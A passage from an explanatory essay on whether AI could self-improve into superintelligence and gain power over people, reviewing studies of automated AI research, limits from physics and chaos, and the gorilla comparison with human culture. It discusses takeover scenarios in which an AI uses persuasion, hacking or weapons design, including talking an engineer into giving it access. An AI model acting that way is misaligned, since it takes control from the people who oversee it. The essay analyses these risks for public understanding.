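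Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the point needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are likely getting close. They base this on the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence. It seems fair to say that the gains are rising but still below that point, though the calculation doesn't show how soon they might reach it.

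AI companies could replace most of the guesswork with data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also want a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model adds to research productivity. A company could run one fairly easily by giving a new model to some teams a few weeks before the others.

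Progress could also speed up while the product stays below 1, because the basic test holds the supply of chips fixed. Better AI brings in revenue, companies spend it on more chips, and the chips allow still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower than the software loop. But outsiders who saw progress accelerate would need to know how much compute had gone into it to tell whether software alone was responsible.

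### Could AI get better only at AI research?

The loop requires AI to get better only at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term.

The reason is that AI learns fastest where a program can check its work. AI might therefore improve quickly at optimising algorithms, software, games and much of mathematics, but slowly at work where success is hard to define. The 52-fold speed-up and the two rejected papers could be early signs of this. There is little sign so far of a boom from broader use of AI. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. That may reflect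 slow adoption more than what the models can do.

A narrow acceleration would be much less dangerous in one respect, because an AI that excelled only at making neural networks cheaper to train would have little means of overriding anyone. It could still do a great deal of harm, for example by breaking into computer systems. That work resembles the programming such an AI would be best at, and a program can partly check it too.

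Narrow progress might not stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to raise benchmark scores could find a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning after release. Such a method would help in fields where data are scarce and answers are hard to check. The acceleration could then broaden with little warning, and economic statistics would be a poor way to detect this early.

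### What do AI researchers think?

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were at universities, and the rest were in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

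Many participants still doubted that progress would be explosive. In sixteen interviews, they gave technical reasons for doubt. Participants named compute as a possible limit in eleven interviews and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce any number of ideas.

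Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics replied that companies have good reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Both arguments may be valid. The groups also differ partly because people who strongly believe in rapid progress leave universities to join the companies.

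The study is more a collection of arguments than a poll. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may care more about the subject than those who didn't. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. A single author developed the categories for the analysis, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place before most of the automation that Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported.

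Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. The first group's main reasons were that companies would not want to help competitors and would rather use scarce compute for their own research. If this group is right, the first months of an acceleration might not show up in any public index, because the models responsible would not be publicly available.

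Forecasts differ just as widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029. The median expert put it at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Both forecasts could be right, because Clark's is about full automation rather than the pace of growth.

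Field and colleagues also asked participants what evidence would change their minds. One suggested a tenfold rise in AI researchers' productivity. Several mentioned METR's time horizon, and one was waiting for it to reach 40 hours, which he thought might take another five doublings. By mid-2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at fourfold, and the time horizon had reached at least 16 hours, the longest METR could reliably measure.

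## How far above human ability could it go?

Even if AI progress becomes self-reinforcing, step 3 of the argument requires it to go far past human ability before it reaches a limit. The limits on biological minds need not apply to machines, so the best human minds may not mark the upper limit of intelligence, even though nobody has met anything cleverer.

### Why the brain is an unlikely limit

A human brain has to fit inside a skull and pass through a birth canal. It runs on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. A data centre has none of these limits. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, reports his claim that electronic components can work about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. Developers can also copy a program, edit a copy without harming the original,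 and sometimes let the copies share memories, whereas every human child has to start learning from nothing.

These figures show that physics allows much faster processing than the brain's. They don't mean that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person, because a large model does billions of calculations for each fragment of text.

Bostrom describes three ways an intellect could far exceed ours. One is speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does, only much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would finish a year's work in under nine hours, but a week-long experiment would feel like a 19-year wait.

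A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A million copies of a good medical researcher could divide up everything ever published about cancer and share their findings the same day. This approach works best on jobs that can be split into parts. According to the reading group's summary, a person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once might be only slightly quicker than one.

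A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people can do things that no other animal can. It might see how thousands of genes interact as easily as we recognise a face. Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually produce the others, since a fast enough mind would have time to design a deeper one. AI could therefore far surpass us without having any thought too deep for a human.

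### Is the human range a small one?

Yudkowsky thinks a dull person and a brilliant one are close together on the whole scale of possible minds, though they seem very far apart to us. He compares people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine and slightly different ornaments, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.

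His reason comes from genetics. If a new mental ability needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten (0.5¹⁰ is 1 in 1,024), so natural selection has little chance to favour the combination. Complicated mental machinery must therefore be common to nearly everyone, and Einstein can't have had a fundamentally different kind of brain. If so, we can infer very little about the best possible minds from the best human ones.

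In games, machines have mostly been slow to climb from the level of a poor human player to that of the best. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) finds that programs took 49 years to go from playing like beginners in 1957 to overtaking the highest human rating in 2006. Go took more than 30 years, ending in 2017 when the program AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). In the video game StarCraft, the climb from beginner to high professional took about twenty years, according to AI Impacts. Image classification was much quicker, taking three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

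AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* notes that chess and Go may be exceptions, because board games resemble one another. The record is still decent evidence against the idea that AI always surpasses human ability quickly. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about minds, because a beginner and a grandmaster have the same kind of brain, and much of the gap between them comes from practice. The programs also improved only as fast as human programmers and chip makers could improve them.

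### What happened above the human level

Chess also has the longest record of machine progress beyond the best human players. By AI Impacts' figures, the best program's Elo rating rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in 2020. Programs gained 43 points a year while climbing through the human range and 47 a year above it, so their progress did not slow at the human level.

The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Taken at face value, the 2020 program's lead of 676 points means expected odds of about 49 to one. Programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so the comparison with people is rough. *ELO progression measured by year*, a hobbyist's table on rebel13.nl, shows the best engine gaining 585 points between 2006 and 2021, with no slowdown towards the end. Stockfish, a free chess program, gained up to another 44 points with its September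 2026 release. Its developers had already described the previous version as stronger than any human, even on old or low-end computers.

A single program can pass through the whole range of human chess ability much faster than the field did. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaZero, which was given the rules of chess but no human games. It began with random moves, played against itself on 5,000 specialised chips, and overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours, though researchers had needed decades to find a method like this. The fully trained version then played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. It won because it was better at choosing which positions to examine, since it searched only about 80,000 a second against Stockfish's 70 million.

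*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) includes a bet that AlphaZero would win 100 chess games before all the world's grandmasters, working together and taking a whole day over each move, won one. Yet AlphaZero's play mostly agreed with human theory, and it rediscovered openings that people had used for hundreds of years rather than finding a secret shortcut to victory.

The paper takes this as a sign that superintelligence is not omnipotence, which seems right. People already understood a good deal of chess, and there was no hidden trick for a machine to find. But the grandmasters would still lose, because slightly better moves throughout a game are enough to win. An AI could therefore beat us consistently with ideas we would recognise.

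### Why games may be a poor guide

AlphaZero had perfect conditions for learning because it knew all the rules, could play as many games as its chips allowed, and got a definite result from every game. Most important work lacks these conditions. A doctor, for example, can't treat the same patient a million times to find out which treatment works best.

Mathematics is closer to chess, because a program can check a formal proof line by line, though no program can check whether a theorem was worth proving or whether a new definition will lead to new research. In the 2026 tests of AI research, agents likewise did much better when something could score their work.

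For some abilities, it isn't clear what "superhuman" would mean. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, a forum post, says that many abilities people care about are more like persuasion than chess. Whether someone is persuasive depends on the audience and the setting, and an ordinary office job needs soft skills that are hard to measure. An AI could be far better than people at one part of such a job and worse at another.

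Poor feedback makes an ability harder to train, but it doesn't limit how strong that ability can become. People become persuasive without anybody giving them a score, and a machine might too. The games show that human ability is no barrier where feedback is plentiful, but they don't show how far or how fast AI will improve elsewhere.

### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, argued for a much lower ceiling in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He thinks intelligence, whether an octopus's or a human's, is always specialised for a particular body and environment. He also thinks most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. Children who grow up without human culture don't develop normal human abilities, and people with extraordinary IQs don't take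 over the world. On this view, improving the brain alone would bring limited gains, like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing anything else.

Chollet appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem averages over worlds with no patterns. In such a world, a coin that had come up heads a thousand times in a row would be just as likely to come up tails next. Our world has patterns, and reasoning that works on Earth also works on the Moon. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also dismissed this use of the theorem, but found some valuable criticisms elsewhere in Chollet's essay.

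Yudkowsky's answer about geniuses is also convincing. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's and did not run 10,000 times faster, so we can't infer from his life what a mind with those advantages would achieve. Chollet's reasoning also seems to imply that humans couldn't have become much more capable than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too.

The argument about culture is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky points out that Go masters learn from a vast store of past games, whereas AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, taught itself in three days to play better than any of them. That worked because everything there is to know about Go follows from its rules, but a machine can't discover whether a drug is safe by playing against itself.

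That still isn't enough to establish Chollet's conclusion. Today's models have richer surroundings than a person growing up in a jungle, because they are trained on much of what humanity has written and companies then connect them to tools. A better mind could also make better use of the same surroundings. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have to wait for ordinary computers, and he suggests that progress might speed up only fiftyfold. Both numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an AI could lose most of its advantage by depending on its surroundings and still have an enormous one.

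### How far away are the limits of physics?

Computation uses energy and produces heat, so there must be a limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how far away that limit is.

For software, Forethought compares the human brain, which does about 10²⁴ calculations over a lifetime of learning, with a future model trained using 10²⁹. If the two kinds of calculation are equally useful, matching the brain's efficiency would be a 100,000-fold improvement. Software could improve beyond that, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and the brain didn't evolve to be the best possible design. Forethought multiplies by another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ to account for this and estimates a total improvement of about 10¹², which is closer to an educated guess than a measurement.

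The estimate for chips has a firmer basis because erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. One joule is enough for at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures, or 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations at about ten erasures each. Chips managed about 10¹³ calculations per joule when Forethought wrote, which leaves room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement. Present chip designs could probably achieve only about 200-fold of that. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go beyond the limit.

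Finally, the world could make more chips. Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could support about 10⁵ times as much AI computing as in 2025, and that capturing all the sun's energy would allow another factor of 10⁹.

Better software alone would leave room for four thousandfold jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Adding better chips would raise the total to six, and adding Earth-based chip production would raise it to nearly eight. Even if the software estimate is a million times too high, software alone would still allow two. Returns to research could fall below 1 long before any of these limits, and nobody knows how much ability the later jumps would bring. But there is no physical reason to expect AI to stop near the human level.

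### Problems that stay hard for any mind

Some problems are beyond any reasoner because they have too many possibilities to check. A modern encryption key with 256 bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Suppose the only way to find the right one is to try them all, and each attempt uses only as much energy as erasing one bit at Landauer's limit. Even with the entire output of the sun, the search would take more than a trillion times the present age of the universe.

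In practice, a thief looks for a flaw in the software or tricks somebody into handing over the password instead of trying every key. Many other hard problems have answers that are good enough. Stockfish, for example, beats people at chess even though nobody has worked out perfect play.

Prediction runs into a different limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. Suppose they double every two days. If the error in today's measurements is e₀, the error after t days is

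e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/2).

A forecast is useful until the error reaches some level E, which happens after

t = 2 × log₂(E/e₀) days.

Measurements ten times better divide e₀ by ten. This adds 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days, however good the forecast was before.

| Improvement in measurements | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 |

Extending weather forecasts by a whole year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times better. A superintelligence with a perfect theory of the atmosphere would need the same improvement, because the missing information is about the current state of the air. If wars and markets are chaotic in the same way, no mind could plan them in detail years ahead.

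However, people often control things they can't predict. A pilot doesn't know which gusts will hit the plane in an hour, but corrects for each one as it comes. An AI that reacted quickly could similarly do without long forecasts.

Some knowledge also requires experiments. If two theories fit all the existing evidence, thinking harder won't reveal which is true, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years. A better scientist would need fewer experiments and learn more from each. Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience to solve a particular problem, but he objects that we can't infer from this whether it needs three days or thirty years. His objection is fair, and the time needed probably varies greatly between fields.

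### Which ceiling would defeat the argument?

There could be a ceiling on how intelligent a machine can become, or a ceiling on what intelligence can achieve. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* makes a similar distinction. It considers it quite plausible that AI would leave human experts far behind soon after taking over AI research, but much less certain that a large supply of such AI could produce science-fiction technology within a couple of years. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book, calls human brain power arguably the chief limit on the development of civilisation. If he is right, the technology should follow quickly from the intelligence, but it could take a lot longer if laboratories and factories matter just as much.

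A ceiling on intelligence would defeat step 3 only if it were just above human level, and perhaps not even then. If no machine could ever think more deeply than Alan Turing, a company might still run a million machines that matched him, each at a hundred times human speed. To defeat step 3, the ceiling would also have to apply to speed and numbers, and the physical estimates suggest that it doesn't.

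Step 4 could fail if there is a limit to what intelligence can achieve, even if intelligence itself has no limit. Chess probably has such a limit, since experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, no intelligence could beat an opponent who never made a mistake. But people make enough mistakes for AlphaZero to beat them.

So the ceiling would have to be low in the activities that could give a machine power over people, such as persuasion, breaking into computers, designing weapons and planning. The limits from physics and mathematics don't seem to set a low ceiling on these activities. An AI that could not forecast next month's weather or guess an encryption key might still be able to talk an engineer into giving it access.

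## What does the comparison with animals say, and what gave humans power over them?

Nobody has ever dealt with anything much more intelligent than a human, so there is no direct evidence about whether an AI could turn its abilities into power over people. Most writers rely instead on a comparison with animals. People are far more intelligent than gorillas, and they decide what happens to gorillas. Machines far more intelligent than people might likewise decide what happens to us.

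The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, called this the gorilla problem. The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and he wrote that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Scientific American reports a genetic estimate that the lineages split about ten million years ago. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. Russell thinks they might, if developers build machines that are unsure what people want and therefore let people switch them off. But in an interview (Russell and Woodson, 2020), he complained that nobody had yet offered even a plausible story about how a less intelligent species could control a more intelligent one forever.

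Bostrom had made the same comparison in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that our fate would likewise depend on a superintelligent machine. He added that we have the advantage of making the first move.

In a talk in October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton said that people consider themselves more intelligent than chickens and so give them no rights (ABC Color, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, 2026). He hopes the relationship between AI and people will be more like that of a mother and her baby. The mother is far more intelligent, but the baby's crying can determine what she does because her instincts push her to respond. In the example of the mother and baby, the outcome depends on what the more intelligent side wants.

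Yudkowsky and Soares open the first chapter of their 2025 book with a parable about gods who compete to make their species dominate the Earth. Two million years ago, the god of the early humans announces that the game is nearly won. The other gods can't see why, since these humans are soft and have no claws or armour.

### Two arguments in one

Writers use the comparison to support two claims. One is that ability can jump suddenly, because a fairly small change from an ape's brain seems to have led to spaceflight. The other is that the more able side ends up in control. Edoardo Campanella, an economist writing in the Taipei Times, combines the two claims when he says that humans crossed a threshold beyond which no other primate could compete with them.

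The claim about a sudden jump depends on how fast human abilities grew, while the claim about control depends on why those abilities gave humans power. Speed doesn't affect the second claim, because gorillas would be in just as weak a position today if humans had taken fifty million years to become so capable. The rest of this section is about control.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. With that definition, the argument runs as follows:

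1. People are much more intelligent than gorillas.
2. People have power over gorillas because they are more intelligent.
3. Superintelligent machines would be much more intelligent than people.
4. Unless something prevents it, these machines would therefore have power over people.

The two cases have little in common except a large gap in intelligence between two parties that share a planet. The argument therefore works only if intelligence itself gave humans their power, as the word "because" in the second line claims. If people owe their power to something that merely accompanied their intelligence, a machine could have the intelligence without the power.

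Many writers take for granted that intelligence gave humans dominion over the planet. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, is one example. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes that companies and countries racing to build superhuman AI also assume that intelligence equals power.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. One species can therefore be much more intelligent than another for millions of years without gaining significant power over it.

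People also don't have the most power over the least intelligent animals. Rats are less intelligent than gorillas, but they thrive in our cities even though we put out a great deal of poison. Gorillas are much easier to wipe out because a female has one baby every four to six years and needs a forest to raise it in.

### How much power do people have?

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, describes gorillas as on the edge of annihilation. This is truer of eastern gorillas, which number only in the thousands, than of western gorillas. A survey by Samantha Strindberg and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in 2018, estimated that there were about 360,000 western gorillas in 2013 and that their number was falling by 2.7% a year. At that rate, about 250,000 would be left today, or one for every 33,000 people. The International Union for Conservation of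 Nature lists both species as critically endangered.

Hunting, Ebola and the loss of forest have caused most of the decline in gorillas, and few of the people involved wanted that result. Mountain gorillas, a subspecies of the eastern gorilla, have done better because people decided to protect them. Armed guards and vets helped their number in the Virunga Mountains rise from about 250 in 1981 to 604 in 2016. Human choices explain both the decline and the recovery, so Bostrom's sentence about the gorillas' fate is accurate.

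The effect on mammals as a whole is even larger. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Lior Greenspoon and colleagues, 2023) estimated the total weight of the world's mammals.

| Group | Weight (million tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 | 58% |
| People | 390 | 36% |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 40 | 4% |
| Wild mammals on land | 20 | 2% |

A species' total weight doesn't show how much power it has, since livestock outweigh people and decide nothing. There are so many cattle and so few wild animals because people wanted it that way or didn't care enough to prevent it.

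It is less clear when this power began. *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* (Anthony Barnosky and colleagues, 2004) counts more than 150 genera (groups of closely related species) of large animals alive 50,000 years ago. At least 97 had died out by 10,000 years ago. Many disappeared soon after people arrived, as in Australia and the Americas, but the climate was also changing, especially at the end of the last ice age.

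Researchers still disagree about how much humans and climate each contributed to the extinctions. In 2014, a worldwide comparison by Christopher Sandom and colleagues found that the pattern of extinctions matched the spread of humans much better than it matched changes in climate. But in 2021, Mathew Stewart and colleagues found that declines in large animals in North America followed the climate rather than the size of the human population.

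New Zealand is a clearer case. Polynesian settlers arrived around 1300 and killed off the moa, giant flightless birds, within about 150 years, while the climate changed little. Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated in 2014 that fewer than 2,500 people were enough to do this. So a small number of people with simple weapons could wipe out a whole group of large animals long before modern science and industry.

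### Are our brains that different?

If intelligence explains human power, we might expect the human brain to be exceptional. The New York Review of Books reports that a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours, but more than three times the size expected for a mammal of its weight. Apes had unusually large brains long before humans existed.

The number of neurons, the cells that process information, may be a better measure than brain size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues measured it in human and elephant brains by dissolving the tissue and counting the cell nuclei. Their figures for apes are estimates based mainly on brain size. The cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain, handles much of perception, planning and language.

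| Species | Brain size (cm³) | Neurons in the brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 400 | 28 billion | 6 billion |
| Gorilla | 500 | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Human | 1,350 | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4,600 | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The human brain has about 2.6 times as many neurons as a gorilla's, but fewer than twice as many in the cortex. According to Herculano-Houzel, the human brain is roughly what we would expect if a primate brain were enlarged to our size. An elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as ours, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement.

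A 2014 study by Heidi Mortensen and colleagues counted about 37 billion neurons in the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human number. Pilot whales live in groups and may well be very intelligent, but they have no hands and can't light a fire under water. Counting methods differ, and neurons can be connected in different ways, so neuron counts don't directly measure intelligence. They do show that power over other species is not proportional to brain size.

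### Small children and apes take the same test

Another explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that build up over generations because people learn from one another. The people who invented the bow, the boat and the vaccine all built on earlier knowledge. On this view, humans became powerful mainly because they could keep what earlier people had discovered and add to it.

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on this question. The researchers gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. The physical tests included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. In the social tests, the apes and children had to follow someone's gaze, understand a pointing gesture or copy a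 solution they had just seen.

| Group | Physical tests (correct) | Social tests (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees at dealing with objects, but did much better at learning from others and understanding them. If humans were more intelligent in general, the children should have done better on both kinds of test. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special social skills that develop early and let children absorb the knowledge around them, which then improves their other abilities.

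The experiment has weaknesses. A human always gave the tests, which may have helped the children follow gestures. The apes lived in sanctuaries, many of them as orphans, while the children came from ordinary families. Critics such as the primatologist Christophe Boesch have argued that differences like these make the comparison unfair. A toddler's brain is also far from fully developed, so equal scores at that age don't show that adult humans and chimpanzees would be equally good at physical problems without culture.

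### Clever people in the wrong place

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, collects cases in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) in which intelligent adults had to survive without the knowledge they needed. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared properly. The explorers learned to gather and pound nardoo but seem to have missed important steps in preparing it. They grew weaker despite eating plenty of it, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

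Sir John Franklin's expedition to the Canadian Arctic is a similar case. It set out in 1845 with two well-equipped ships, which became trapped in ice near King William Island. All 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries. When Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, he learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and his crew did well.

The case is a little weaker than these stories suggest. Franklin's men were already ill, and over a hundred people arriving at once would probably have struggled to find enough food even with Inuit skills. Some castaways have also survived alone for years. Still, the explorers were as intelligent as the people around them, so a difference in intelligence can't explain why one group starved where the other could live. Carlsmith accepts this in a footnote, saying that a single untaught human would plausibly do worse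 than a chimpanzee in many environments.

Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* gives the usual list of advantages that let people hold off stronger animals: technology, strength of numbers and cunning. Only cunning could belong to a person alone. Strength of numbers requires other people, and technology such as a tranquilliser gun depends on thousands of earlier inventions.

### Can a small population forget?

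Henrich's most disputed case is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago and left around 4,000 people with no outside contact. By Henrich's account, they gradually lost bone tools, fitted winter clothing and fishing equipment, though their ancestors had had at least some of these. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits on record.

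In a 2004 paper, Henrich explained how this could happen even if nobody became less intelligent. Suppose that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but occasionally someone has a lucky idea and does better. The average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where N is the number of learners. α measures how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, and β measures how much the learners' results vary. A larger population has more chances of a lucky improvement, which is why N appears in the formula. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can keep a skill:

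N = e^(α/β − 0.577).

The ratio α/β is higher for skills that are harder to copy. In an example with invented values, a fairly easy skill with a ratio of 7 needs about 600 people to sustain it, while a harder one with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,600. A population of 4,000 would keep the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one.

The anthropologist Dwight Read replied that toolkits depend mainly on climate, food and how far people have to travel. Tasmanians may have given up fish because seals and shellfish provided more energy for less work. If so, they had no reason to keep making fishing equipment. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argued more generally that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence does not support models of this kind. Older writers used claims of Tasmanian decline to portray the islanders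 as inferior, which is a reason to be careful with thin evidence.

Laboratory experiments give the mechanism some support. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked groups of up to 16 people to design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at keeping and improving the complicated designs. So Henrich may be right that skills depend on the number of people who share them, even if Tasmania is a poor example.

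### Three hundred thousand years of waiting

Human history provides stronger evidence that large brains alone were not enough to give humans power over animals. The oldest known fossils of our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old, and those people's brains were already as large as ours. Farming began about 12,000 years ago. For 96% of our history, then, people lived by hunting and gathering and were fairly rare.

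Looking only at brain size may miss a later change. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, found that the brain reached its present rounded form only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. People may have become more intelligent around that time, though nobody knows whether the shape made any difference. Even if the brain reached this form as late as 35,000 years ago, farming took another 23,000 years to appear.

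The climate may have caused part of the delay. The ice-age climate was cold, dry and unstable, and Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that it made farming practically impossible. This is a good explanation for why farming started in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the ice age. It also means that equally intelligent people had much more or much less power depending on their surroundings. The changes of the past 300 years are even harder to attribute to brains, because human biology has hardly changed in that time, while people have acquired engines, antibiotics and nuclear weapons.

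Neanderthals also complicate the claim that intelligence gave humans their power. Their brains were at least as large as ours, and they made sophisticated tools and used fire. They vanished about 40,000 years ago, after our own species had spread into Europe and Asia. Some of them had children with our ancestors, so most people outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA. Researchers have attributed their disappearance to competition, changes in climate, inbreeding and the small size of their scattered groups. We don't know whether Neanderthals were as intelligent as we are. If they were, something other than intelligence decided which species survived. If they were less intelligent, a large brain is an unreliable sign of intelligence.

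### Intelligence is necessary but not enough

Intelligence still matters despite the evidence about culture, because human culture is of little use to an animal that can't absorb it. In the late 1940s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home like a human child. She had human teachers, tools and conversation around her all day. After years of training, she could say about four words. This was partly because a chimpanzee's vocal tract is badly suited to speech, but apes that learned to communicate with signs or symbols never came close to an ordinary child's language either.

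Individual intelligence therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for the kind of power people have. A species also needs ways to pass on what it learns, enough members to retain that knowledge, and a body or tools that can put it to use. Bostrom's explanation allows for much of this. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, he writes that a modest advantage in general intelligence led to language, technology and complex social organisation, and that the advantage compounded as each generation built on the last.

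This weakens the argument from gorillas in one respect. If most human power comes from accumulated knowledge and cooperation, a single machine cleverer than any person would not automatically have power over all of us. Like Burke and Wills, it might be intelligent but lack the skills or help it needed.

### Would machines have their own culture?

The reply is that an AI would start with much of the knowledge that people took thousands of years to accumulate, because its training text contains it. A model could probably explain how to prepare nardoo better than Burke and Wills could have. The text does not contain the skills that nobody has put into words.

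AI systems can also pass on all their abilities by being copied, whereas a human apprentice may train for years and still learn only part of a skill. In Henrich's formula, α would then be zero, and even a tiny population would lose nothing from one generation to the next. Turing suggested something similar in a 1951 lecture that Russell quotes, saying that thinking machines would not die and could talk to one another "to sharpen their wits".

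Carlsmith adds that AI systems could form groups and create new technology, as people do. He notes that corporations are more capable than individuals in some ways but still depend on human abilities and values, while a corporation made up entirely of AI systems would not.

But copying has limits. A thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and Henrich's formula depends on learners getting different results. Because a model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, a copy that discovers something has to write it down for the others or wait until developers train a new model on it. Sharing discoveries this way is closer to human culture than to a single shared mind, although machines can read and write much faster than we can.

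Culture also includes farms, laboratories, armies and laws. An AI could learn how all of these work and still control none of them. But the comparison with animals still applies despite the importance of culture, because machines could have most of what made human culture powerful, and their culture could grow much faster than ours did.

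## Does the step from apes to humans suggest that AI could leap ahead suddenly?

Some people also use the comparison with apes to argue that AI could leap ahead suddenly. Animals had existed for more than 500 million years before any of them lit a fire. Then, within a few million years, fairly small changes to an ape's brain led to farming, cities and spaceflight. If small changes in design can make that much difference, an AI company might train a model much like its last one and get something enormously more capable. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a forum post, describes human evolution as the usual evidence for expecting a sudden jump.

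### Did better brains get harder to make?

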